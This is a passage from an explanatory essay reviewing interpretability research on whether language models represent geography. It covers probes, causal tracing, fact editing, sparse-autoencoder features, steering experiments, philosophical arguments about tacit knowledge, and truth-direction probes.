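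Barenholtz filled this gap by averaging the static vectors of the words in each name and fitting the same kind of probe. With three different sets of vectors, R² was 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. Llama-2 scored at least 0.88, so in terms of accuracy, Marcus's doubt was unfounded for these models.

Places further east tended to have static vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", the names of American universities. Places further south were closer to "Madagascar" and "dengue". Such associations are good indicators of a country or region, and Barenholtz found that most of the language models' advantage also came from choosing the right country.

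An average of word vectors can't tell two places with the same name apart. So Barenholtz also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to that article and from the articles it shares links with. These vectors existed for 89 per cent of the places. On the held-out places among them, he obtained these results (the first figure in each pair is for latitude and the second for longitude):

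| Source of the numbers | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error in km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

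The article vectors match Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion weights, on R², but Pythia's median error is less than half as large. R² penalises large errors most heavily, so Pythia was probably closer for most places and far off for some. Llama-2 does better than the article vectors on every measure. Barenholtz points out that the comparison also favours the article vectors. Each vector is already tied to the right place, which a language model has to infer from the name, and the vectors were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the list of places.

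He also removed from Llama-2's activations whatever a linear formula could predict from the static word vectors. This removed at most a third of the variation, but R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variation in random directions made almost no difference. The probe therefore relied mostly on information that the static vectors also carry, mainly about which country a place is in.

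Some of the score can be obtained without a corpus. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) predicted the coordinates from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name, with an R² of 0.61 for the world and 0.46 for the United States. Spelling often indicates a language. About a quarter of the names on the world list also came with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe that has learned where Iowa is can place that county without any information from the model.

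Garg, an independent researcher whose paper is a preprint, proposes scoring probes by how much of the remaining range they cover. For the largest Llama-2, this is

(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) ≈ 0.77,

so spelling is far from explaining the whole result. His figure also puts the static word vectors in a different light. At 0.50 to 0.59 they did no better than spelling, so their score alone is weak evidence that they carry geography from the corpus. (The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Garg also tried more flexible formulas and Barenholtz had to leave out names without vectors.) The article vectors are the stronger rival to the language models.

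Barenholtz concludes that decoding can't by itself show whether a model represents the world or associations between words. He doesn't claim that language models lack world models. Their advantage might come from a richer record of those associations or from something of a different kind, and his comparisons can't fully separate these explanations. The largest model he tested was Llama-2-7B, and he didn't examine whether the models use the information a probe can read from them.

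Barenholtz's argument accepts Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world. But patterns of co-occurrence can themselves match the layout of places, so one could say that the article vectors contain a rough map too. On that reading, Barenholtz has shown that maps are easy to get from text, and Llama-2 may just have a better one. If a world model has to be something the system uses, though, a successful probe isn't enough to show that either the article vectors or Llama-2 contains one.

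Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location differs from what one would expect from the words around their names. Cayenne, for example, uses the euro and belongs to France but is in South America. Cayenne alone wouldn't prove much, since many texts mention where it is. A large set of obscure exceptions would be more informative, particularly if a model located them correctly and static vectors didn't.

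### Inside cities and in newer models

The models may not have a map of New York City at all. Using only the spelling of place names there, Garg got an R² of 0.33 (margin of error 0.29 to 0.37), compared with 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 and 0.36 for the largest. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which a probe can learn to use. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one borough at a time, the proximity error for the largest model was 0.433, not much better than chance. Because the largest model did relatively well on New York, they had suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of cities. A simpler explanation, given Garg's result, is that larger models make better use of clues in the names.

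Chu, Wang and colleagues looked for city maps in three newer models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the models locations in Los Angeles, grouped the resulting activations by similarity, and coloured a map of the city by group. Before any extra training, the colours were scattered almost at random. When asked to describe a location in Los Angeles, two of the three models did worse than a description picked at random from the city's Airbnb listings. That comparison is hard on the models, because descriptions were scored on how closely their wording matched a real listing, and any other listing at least has the right style.

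Chu and colleagues then trained the models on listings paired with their coordinates, written as ordinary text, and tested them on parts of Los Angeles that the training data didn't cover. Their descriptions scored 0.53 to 0.54 for similarity to the real ones, against 0.52 for descriptions copied from the four nearest listings in the training data. Giving the models each location as a list of numbers that changes smoothly across the map raised the scores slightly, to between 0.54 and 0.55. So models of this kind can learn to fill small gaps in a city, but only a little better than copying the nearest listings would. Describing a place from its coordinates is also a different task from giving the coordinates of a named place, so a model could fail at it and still have a good map of countries.

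## How a model retrieves a geographic fact, tested by changing its internal states

Neither a good probe score nor an experiment with prompts establishes whether Llama-2 uses location when it completes the Rwanda sentence. Replacing "Rwanda" with "Kenya" should change the answer to "Tanzania", but it also changes the latitude, the neighbours, the capital and many other associations, any of which could be behind the new answer. To find out whether latitude matters, researchers have to change it and leave everything else about Rwanda as it was. That's hard to do by rewriting the sentence, but they can try it inside the network, where they can read and overwrite every activation.

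Switching a state off tests whether the answer needs it, though the result can mislead if another part of the network holds a copy. Swapping in the state that belongs to another place is more informative. Almost any damage can stop a model from answering "Burundi", but if researchers put in Kenya's state and the answer becomes "Tanzania", damage is an unlikely explanation. (Either way, the cause they find lies inside the network, and a causal link between the word and the country is a separate matter.)

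### From the name to the answer

In each layer of a transformer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's activations separately. Because of this division, researchers can follow a fact through the network.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave the 48-layer model GPT-2 XL sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the numbers representing the name, which made "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations for one token in one layer. Most restorations had little effect, but restoring the last token of the name in the middle layers brought back much of the lost probability. In further experiments, they traced this effect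 mainly to the feed-forward steps in those layers.

The last token matters because the network processes text from left to right. If "Burundi" is split into two tokens, "Bur" and "undi", the text could still be about Burgundy at "Bur", and the network has the whole name only at "undi".

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how a model recalls a fact by blocking attention between chosen tokens in chosen layers and measuring how far the right answer's probability fell. They concluded that the early layers assemble the name, and that the feed-forward steps up to the middle of the network add many attributes to the activations at the name's last token, including ones the question doesn't ask about. Information about the question reaches the end of the prompt separately. In later layers, attention at the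 end of the prompt picks out the attribute that fits the question.

If the model handles Rwanda the same way, the activations for "Rwanda" would come to include a capital, a continent, some languages and perhaps a southern neighbour, and the later layers would select the neighbour. These steps could overlap, because "to the south of" comes before the name in the Rwanda sentence. The process resembles looking up an entry in an almanac and doesn't require a map, although the network could still use one to work out the entry.

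### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Meng and colleagues then tried to change such an entry. They treated one matrix of weights W in a middle layer as a memory. When the network reaches the end of "Eiffel Tower", the layer computes a list of numbers k\*, which acts as a key, and multiplying it by W produces a second list, the value, which contributes to the answer "Paris". They searched for a new value v\* that made the network answer "Rome" instead, and changed the weights to

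W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*),

where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. If we multiply W′ by k\*, the fraction contributes exactly v\* − Wk\*, so the result is v\* as intended. For any other key k, the value shifts by the same amount multiplied by

s = k\*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Suppose for simplicity that C is the identity matrix, that the tower's key is (1, 0) and that the Louvre's key is (0.3, 0.95). Then s = 0.3, and the Louvre's value moves 30 per cent as far as the tower's. The value of a landmark whose key is (0, 1) doesn't move.

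After the edit, the model placed the tower in Rome even when the prompt used different wording. So the network's computation at the tower's name can determine the answer. But this doesn't show that the network had stored the original fact in the edited weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the layers where restoring activations helped most were not reliably the best layers to edit. A strong enough signal for "Rome" at the tower's name may override whatever the rest of the network contributes.

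If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would also be in Italy and closer to the Colosseum than to the Louvre. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact also changed the facts that follow from it. They also checked whether facts that should stay the same did. For example, a model given the new fact that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also change its answer about who Jack's siblings are. The editing methods they tried, including the one Meng and colleagues had used, often failed to carry an edit through to its consequences. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked best.

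*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports the same weakness. Edited models usually repeated the new fact correctly but did very badly on questions that combined it with another fact. A model edited to name a new prime minister might still name the previous one's spouse when asked who the prime minister is married to.

One reason may be timing. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied two-step questions in unedited models. They found that a network often works out the answer to the first step partway through its layers, which may leave too few layers for the second. They could correct many of the wrong answers by copying activations from a later layer back to an earlier one. An edit may fail for a similar reason if a question describes the Eiffel Tower without naming it and the network identifies the tower only after passing the layer that holds the edit.

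These failures are evidence against the idea that the model has one map and the edit moves the tower to another point on it. If every answer about the tower's surroundings depended on that point, they should all have changed together. The failures are weaker evidence about whether the unedited model has a map, since Meng and colleagues chose v\* to make the network output "Rome" and didn't try to change any coordinates. Such an edit could change the city the model names while leaving a map inside it unchanged.

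### The features for Rwanda and Texas

In the experiments on editing, researchers chose what to change by token and layer. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to find states that correspond to recognisable subjects. They worked at Anthropic on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from that year, and trained a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder to approximate the activations x halfway through the model as

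x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f says how strongly the feature is active. Training penalised large values of f, so that fewer than 300 of the roughly 34 million features were active on a typical token. The sum accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

One of the features is for Rwanda. It is active on the country's name and on descriptions of the country. The passages that activated it most strongly include one about coltan exports, one about travellers arriving at the border with Tanzania and one about President Paul Kagame. Because the feature responds to all of these, it isn't just a record of the letters in the name.

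But this is evidence about what switches the feature on, and Templeton and colleagues treat its effect on the output as a separate claim. They illustrated such effects with other features. For example, when they held a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can influence the output, though at a strength that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

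The Rwanda feature is also a category, indicating that the text concerns Rwanda but not, by itself, where Rwanda is. The angles between features might reflect geography. Templeton and colleagues found that the features for Alcatraz and the Presidio were close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions such as the Isle of Skye were further still. So closeness between features depends partly on physical distance and partly on similarity of kind.

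A model may also have information about a place without having a feature specific to that place. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They point out that a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A model could similarly represent Burundi through a combination of features for the Great Lakes region, French-speaking countries and landlocked countries.

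*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) traces how a model retrieves a fact in more detail. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model could have learned to connect Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin, or it could first work out that the state is Texas.

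Researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of features and used it to trace which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. These, together with features that favour naming a capital, activated features that favour "Austin". There was also a direct path from the Dallas features to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to have used both the direct path and the two-step route through Texas.

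The researchers then tested the result in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating the features that another prompt had produced for California. The answer changed to "Sacramento". Features for Georgia led to "Atlanta", and features for British Columbia led to "Victoria". The method also worked with China and the Byzantine Empire, whose capital the model gave as Constantinople, though some swaps needed a stronger intervention than others.

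A model that merely connected "Dallas" with "Austin" wouldn't respond this way. This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal state for Texas, since replacing that internal state with another produced the matching answer. But this is one prompt, and Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The experiment also tested only categorical relations between named things, "the state containing" and "the capital of", which a model could handle from lists.

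One could run the same test on "The capital of the country to the south of Rwanda is". If replacing the network's internal representation of Burundi with that of Zambia changed the answer to "Lusaka", Burundi would be a step in the computation. The test would not show how the network got from Rwanda to Burundi, the step where it would use a map if it had one.

### Pushing places across the map

A test of coordinates has to change a position and leave the name alone. The published experiments only partly manage this.

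Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons in Llama-2 whose weights resembled the directions their probes had found. They found some whose activity varied with a place's position and others whose activity varied with dates. When they fixed one time neuron's activity at different values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which songs, films and books had come out. Since decades form an ordered scale, this suggests that the model uses something like a coordinate for time. For place, they switched neurons off and checked which texts the model then predicted less well. A neuron that only helped to distinguish Africa from Europe could give the same result as one that encoded latitude.

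Chen and colleagues came closer in *More than Correlation*. They gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, the prompt "… is located in the country of", with the name of a city and its district at the start. In the 12th of 24 layers, they changed the activations at the end of the name in 80 small steps, each bringing the probe's estimate closer to the city's true location. When the model continued from the altered activations, the share of cities for which it gave the right country rose by only 0.18 percentage points, or about one city in 550. When they changed the activations in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

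They took the contrast as evidence that the model uses the spatial information. In their view, the model was already performing near its best, so better coordinates helped little, while worse ones hurt a lot. This may be right, but the two pushes probably weren't the same size. When researchers follow the slope of a squared error, each step is proportional to the current error. Suppose a step towards the true location cuts the error by 5 per cent and a step away from it adds 5 per cent. After 80 steps, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 0.2 degrees or grows to almost 500, far outside the range of real coordinates. The 5 per cent is invented, but the imbalance appears with any linear probe trained on squared error. Activations that far from normal could ruin the answer whether or not the model uses location, and for this task the paper gives no comparison with equally large random pushes.

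The paper does make such a comparison for its other task, with the country classifier attached to the last layer. Accuracy rose when the researchers changed the model's internal states to move cities towards their true positions and fell when they moved cities away, while random changes had no effect. When they moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change its answer. Later layers therefore carry the change forward, but the researchers added the classifier, and the model doesn't use it to predict the next word.

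The answers in both tasks were all countries. If the activations contain features for countries and regions, the probe's direction will be a mixture of them, and following it towards Buenos Aires will activate "South America" and weaken "East Asia". The model could therefore be using either coordinates or categories. Asking for distances, as Davis proposes, would separate the two explanations better, as would moving Rwanda south in small steps while asking for its southern neighbour. A model that used coordinates should switch from "Burundi" to "Tanzania" or "Zambia" at about the point where the neighbour changes on a real map, without changing its answers about Rwanda's president.

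*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* deals with objects near each other and leaves geography aside. Its prompts describe arrangements such as a cup above a table. Tehenan and colleagues extracted a direction for each of six relations from the activations of a small Llama model with 3 billion weights, added one of the directions just before the model answered, and asked where the object was. They counted a success when the answer contained the relation they had added:

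| Direction added | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| above | 100 |
| below | 100 |
| left | 100 |
| right | 79 |
| in front | 62 |
| behind | 5 |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it consists of several tokens. That can't be the whole explanation, because "behind" is a single word and did far worse.

The high scores don't show that the direction represents an arrangement of objects, because the change was made at the last token before the answer and success meant producing a particular word. A direction that only made "above" more likely as the next word would also score 100. A harder test would be to add the direction while the model processes the description, then ask it a different question, such as which object would get wet first in the rain.

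Tehenan and colleagues also argue that the directions combine as they would in space. In a three-dimensional summary of the activations, the sum of "above" and "right" pointed within 8 degrees of the direction for "diagonally above and to the right", but in the full activations the angle was 67 degrees. Even the closer match is hard to interpret, because sentences that describe a diagonal position contain both words. So the steering shows control over which category of relation the model names, but it doesn't test whether the model uses coordinates.

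### When the prompt supplies the facts

Qin, Cohen and Reddy directly compared pairwise relations with coordinates in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion weights, two statements about three people or things and then asked a question. Two of the 14 versions of the task used compass directions, one north and south and the other east and west. For example, if the library is north of the museum and the museum is north of the station, is the station south of the library? Other versions used families, ages, heights or genes that activate one another. Models with more than about 10 billion weights generally answered well, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. They can't have memorised the answers about random strings, so they had to work them out from the prompt.

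Their method, which they call a mosaic, works because everything the model retains from the two statements is in the activations computed at those tokens. These activations form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each layer. The researchers record the grids for two prompts and replace rows in one with rows from the other. They then hold the combined grid fixed while the model processes a question. Because the model answers from this grid, the experiment detects only information the model can use, whereas a probe may also detect information it can't.

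In one experiment, Qin and colleagues used a prompt in which Alice has a daughter Beth, who has a daughter Carol, and another with the same relations between Daisy, Eve and Fiona. They replaced the row for the first "Beth" with the row for "Eve". When asked who Eve's mother was, the model then answered "Alice", and it gave Carol as Eve's daughter, so the swap had put Eve's name in Beth's place in the family. If the model had attached the fact to the name, as Geva and colleagues describe for facts learned in training, Eve's row would have carried the label "daughter of Daisy".

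Qin and colleagues infer that a row contains two separable parts, one for the name and one for the role. If so, the parts should add, and subtracting the row for a person as grandmother from the row for the same person as granddaughter should leave only the difference between the roles. They computed this difference from one family, then added it to the grandmother's row in another family and subtracted it from the granddaughter's. The model then usually answered as if the two had swapped roles. They also ruled out that the roles were merely positions in the text, since swapping the information about where the names had appeared made hardly any difference.

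This leaves open how the roles relate to one another. The model may place each person in an internal coordinate system as it processes the prompt, or it may store only the links between neighbours and combine them when a question requires it. These hypotheses make the same predictions for an ordinary question but different ones for a suitable mosaic.

Take two prompts that differ only in the first statement. We can use a single coordinate for the generation, with Alice at 0 and each mother one step above her daughter:

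| Prompt | Alice | Beth | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol. | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The researchers took the grid for the first prompt and replaced the rows from the second "has daughter" to "Carol" with those from the other prompt. If Carol's row contains a coordinate, its value is 0, which puts her in Alice's generation, and the model should identify her as Alice's sister. If the pasted rows contain only the link "daughter of Beth", Carol is still the daughter of Alice's daughter, and the model should identify her as Alice's granddaughter.

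The models generally treated Carol as the granddaughter. Qin and colleagues report similar patterns across the other relations, including directions, and across the models that could do the task. They conclude that the models rely mainly on pairwise links and combine them when needed.

When they reversed the two prompts' roles with Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, some answers fit the coordinate hypothesis instead, while others still fit the links. The model also became worse at the simple question of whether Beth was Carol's mother. Coordinates would explain that more easily than a leftover link would, because the pasted Carol would no longer have the right position relative to Beth. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at the last "daughter" depended on both statements, while those at "Carol" depended mostly on the latest one. So the grid may contain some coordinate-like information alongside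 the links, and Qin and colleagues don't yet know why a model uses one or the other.

The results are also less clear for directions than for families. If the library is south of the museum and the museum is north of the station, the library could be north or south of the station, so the right answer is "Unknown". The models often failed to give that answer in such cases, which makes a shift in their answers harder to interpret. The addition of roles also had exceptions with north and south, east and west, and ahead and behind. Qin and colleagues suspect that later tokens hold copies of the information, which their change did not alter.

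In another experiment, they planted a false memory by editing a few of the stored lists from which attention retrieves names. The model still gave Beth as Alice's daughter, but now gave Daisy as Beth's mother. No family tree fits both answers. They propose that the model converts a name into a role, follows the link to another role and converts that role back into a name. The edit changed only this last step, so the error appeared in one direction. The contradiction therefore shows that whatever representation of the family the model has doesn't force its answers to agree, but it doesn't show that the model lacked a consistent family tree.

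Suppose a prompt states that Burundi is south of Rwanda and Rwanda is south of Uganda. A model could conclude that Burundi is south of Uganda by following these two links, without giving any country a latitude. So correct conclusions about "south of" aren't good evidence that the model has a map. They are evidence that it does more than repeat memorised sentences, because following links also works for countries it has never encountered. But a model that only follows links can't compare two countries unless a chain of links connects them, whereas latitudes would let it compare any pair.

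The study concerns facts given in the prompt, and models may store facts learned in training differently. The result with Eve gives a reason to expect this, because the role could pass from one name to another, whereas earlier studies found attributes attached to the names of familiar things. A model might therefore have a rough map of Africa in its weights and still use links for a paragraph about an unfamiliar library and museum. The experiments also used only three things at a time, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it. With a prompt about 50 towns, placing each on a map as it came up might be more efficient.

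### Whether this amounts to tacit knowledge

These experiments could show that a model uses internal states for places without showing that it knows any geography. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), Céline Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990.

The idea comes from Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned what each sentence means separately. Another has learned the names and predicates and combines them. They understand the same sentences, so we can't tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean. But if an injury destroys what the second speaker has learned about one name, that speaker stops understanding all ten sentences containing it, while the first speaker could lose one of those sentences and keep the other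 nine.

Under Davies's condition, a system tacitly knows a rule only if its various answers that follow the rule have a common cause inside it. Suppose a program answers ten questions about each of ten countries, covering capitals, neighbours and so on. If it stores the hundred answers separately, it fails the condition, even if they all fit the rule. If it has a state for Burundi that contributes to all ten answers about Burundi, it could pass. The system doesn't have to be able to state the rule, just as speakers follow rules of grammar they can't state.

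Davies doubted that neural networks of the kind he knew met this condition. Budding argues that current language models can. She says that we can describe their internal states in terms of what they mean, that the states have a structure the processing responds to, and that the same state plays the same causal role across many cases. Her argument depends on evidence like that from the Dallas experiment. When the researchers replaced the internal state representing Texas, the later steps processed the replacement in the same way and produced the matching capital. Her view has the advantage that experiments can test it, and it doesn't require a model to be conscious or to understand who is asking.

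The strongest objection is that a common cause can be too narrow to count as knowledge of a fact. Evans himself distinguished tacit knowledge from belief for this reason. Someone who believes that a drink is poisonous can use the belief to avoid it, to warn a friend or to murder an enemy, whereas a speaker can use tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule only in using the language. Bob can likewise use what he knows about Burundi for many purposes, such as planning a journey, correcting a misprinted map or working out that Rwanda lies to the north. The edited models are more like the speaker, because the edit about the Eiffel Tower changed their answers to direct questions about its location but often not their answers about what follows from that location.

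Budding can fairly reply that she claims only tacit knowledge, which doesn't require such wide use, and that a clumsy edit may make a model look more fragmented than it is. But this reply narrows her disagreement with Shanahan. He already accepted that a bare model encodes knowledge of some kind, and denied that it knows where Burundi is in the sense that Bob does. To dispute that denial, one would have to show that the same internal state for Burundi contributes to answers about routes, borders and distances as well as to completing one sentence.

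## Whether a model tells the true from the frequent and draws consequences

Someone who knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda can say so however the question is worded, and will disagree with anyone who denies it. They can also say which country lies north of Burundi, and combine the fact with others, for example to work out that a driver going from Kigali to Bujumbura has the morning sun on the left. Researchers have tested language models for each of these abilities, and the results differ a lot between abilities.

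### Naming the usual companion

A model could do well on a quiz about capitals without knowing them, by naming the country that occurs most often with each city. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) estimated how strongly this shortcut affects a model's answers. They studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. The models were trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so the researchers could count what the corpus contained.

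In that corpus, "Paris" appears with "France" in 31,535 sentences and with "Germany" in 3,042. When a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", it may know the fact or may just be giving a word that often appears with "Paris". So Elazar and colleagues also wrote sentences that take the same kind of word but express a different relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of". In one of their examples, the model still answered "France".

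The direct way to measure the effect of frequency would be to change the counts in the corpus and train every model again, which is far too expensive. They estimated it from the existing models instead, with a standard formula for causal effects:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

Here X is whether a word is the subject's most frequent companion, Y is whether the model names it, and Z is the band containing the pair's count. The "do" marks an intervention on X. Suppose half the pairs are in a high-count band, where the model names the most frequent companion 40 per cent of the time and the runner-up 10 per cent, and half are in a low-count band, where the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. The differences are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the estimated effect is ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20 percentage points.

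For the smaller of the two original BERT models, the effect was 18.5 points. A simulated model that always named the most frequent companion scored 100, one that always gave the correct answer scored 0.2, and untrained networks scored close to zero. The effect varied a lot by type of question, averaging 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for places of birth across 25 retrained copies of BERT.

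Elazar and colleagues also estimated how much it helped if the exact sentence had appeared in the corpus, and this effect was only 3 points for the same BERT model. So these models weren't mainly reciting sentences, but that didn't make them reliable when the wording changed. In another of their examples, the model completed "Jayapura is the capital city of" with "Indonesia", and when the blank came earlier, in "The capital city of … is Jayapura", it chose "Nepal". (Jayapura is the capital of Papua, a province of Indonesia.)

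The estimates depend on the researchers having accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which they admit they can't test. Some of the substitute sentences are also flawed. For example, nobody could know how to complete the pattern "[X] has recently moved to [Y] from Tel Aviv". A model that knows what Paris is the capital of might still reasonably guess "France" there. The 57.6 points therefore measure how readily these models fall back on association, not the share of capitals they didn't know.

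Larger models than these have made similar mistakes. Schott, Furman and Bhat (2023), in *Polyglot or Not?*, found that Meta's LLaMA-33B gave "Europe" a higher probability than "Antarctica" after "Cape Monaco is a part of the continent of". Cape Monaco is in Antarctica, but its Wikipedia page mentions many European people and places. On 48,606 prompts about places, in 20 languages, the model was right 89.94 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

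Schott and colleagues divided the probability a model gave the true answer by the average probability it gave some false ones, and counted the fact as known if the result was above 1. The difficulty of this test depends on which false answers are used. Suppose a model gives "Gitega" a probability of 0.1 and "Bujumbura" 0.8 when completing a sentence about Burundi's present capital. If the false answers are four other African cities with 0.02 each, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.02 = 5, and the model passes. If we add Bujumbura to the list, the average of the five is 0.176, the ratio drops to 0.57, and the model fails.

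### Answers that used to be true

For most capitals the usual answer is also the true one, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two the model is following. Burundi is more useful, because decades of older text name Bujumbura, the capital before Gitega. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) treats such facts as functions of time, with a list of correct answers and the dates between which each one held. For Burundi since independence:

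capital(t) = Bujumbura for t from 1962 to 2019, and Gitega for t after that.

Whether the answer "Bujumbura" suggests that a model is following frequency depends on when its training text ends. One of the paper's examples is a Llama-2 chat model that named Tom Wolf as the governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf had left office by then, but the model's training text ended in September 2022, when he was still governor. Outdated training text is a less plausible explanation if a model answers "Bujumbura" and its training text runs to 2023.

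*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested this situation with OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data runs to about 2023. The test has 18 questions whose answers change every few years, such as which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. An answer counted as current if it was right at the end of the training data. Bare models gave the current answer to only 4 per cent of the prompts. They answered 81 per cent with an outdated answer and the other 15 per cent with a name that had never been right.

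Frequency could explain the outdated answers, but so could uncertainty about the date of the text. Before instruction training, a model continues text of unknown date, and an author writing in 2010 would have named Beijing as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. An outdated answer can therefore be a sensible prediction even if the model has learned the newer fact. After instruction training, the models refused to answer more than half of the prompts, and the share of current answers rose to 25 per cent. That share is still low, but the increase suggests the models had already learned some of the newer facts.

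Putting a date in the prompt would separate the explanations better, provided that the model connects facts with dates, which many models do badly. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) tested eight models on up-to-date facts from Wikipedia, and scores fell by 21.7 per cent on average when the models also had to get the dates right. A model could therefore answer "Gitega" and be unable to say when Gitega became the capital.

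Assistants that search the web can learn that Burundi's capital moved to Gitega, but they can also find an outdated page. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), researchers asked models yes/no questions with and without a passage of background text, and some of the passages were out of date. These passages often led models to return to old answers, even when they seemed to have the newer information. A person who knew about the move to Gitega would say that an atlas showing the former capital was out of date.

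### Is there a direction for truth?

A model might output the usual answer and still have some internal state that separates true sentences from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for such a state in Llama-2 in *The Geometry of Truth*, using lists of simple statements, many of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]".

They first had to find out where in the network to look. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE". Then they replaced single activations with those from a run about Toronto, for which the statement is true. The replacements affected the verdict in three places: at the city's name, at the end of the statement (including the full stop), and at the end of the prompt, where the verdict comes next. The activations at the name carry information about the city, and those at the end of the prompt carry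 the verdict. The researchers guessed that the activations at the full stop carry information about whether the whole statement is true.

To find a direction there, they subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Negated statements help test whether this direction tracks truth or just how probable a sentence is. In the largest Llama-2, the correlation between truth and probability is 0.85 for positive statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones, because the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is "France".

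Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes that seem to detect truth are only detecting likely text. A probe fitted to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in lists where the true ones were improbable. In the two larger models, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were over 95 per cent accurate on whether a Spanish word had a given English meaning. So neither a direction for likely text nor one specific to geography can explain all these results.

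Denials have caused more trouble. As Marks and Tegmark report, Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in 2023 that earlier truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". One possible reason is that a probe picks up whether two names go together:

| Sentence | True? | Do the names go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Bujumbura is in Burundi | yes | yes |
| Bujumbura is in Poland | no | no |
| Bujumbura is not in Burundi | no | yes |
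| Bujumbura is not in Poland | yes | no |

If researchers fit a probe to sentences like the top two, they can't tell which column it has learned. A probe that has learned the last column will classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in the early layers of a network. It measures success by the chance that a random true sentence scores higher than a random false one, so guessing would give 0.5. From layer 4 on, probes were almost perfect on sentences without "not". On the negated versions, the same probes scored about 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they almost always scored false sentences above true ones. The problem went away in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the model than on the kind of probe. That would fit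 Marks and Tegmark's finding that their probes carried over to new topics better in larger models. So the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found was real, but it doesn't occur in every model and layer.

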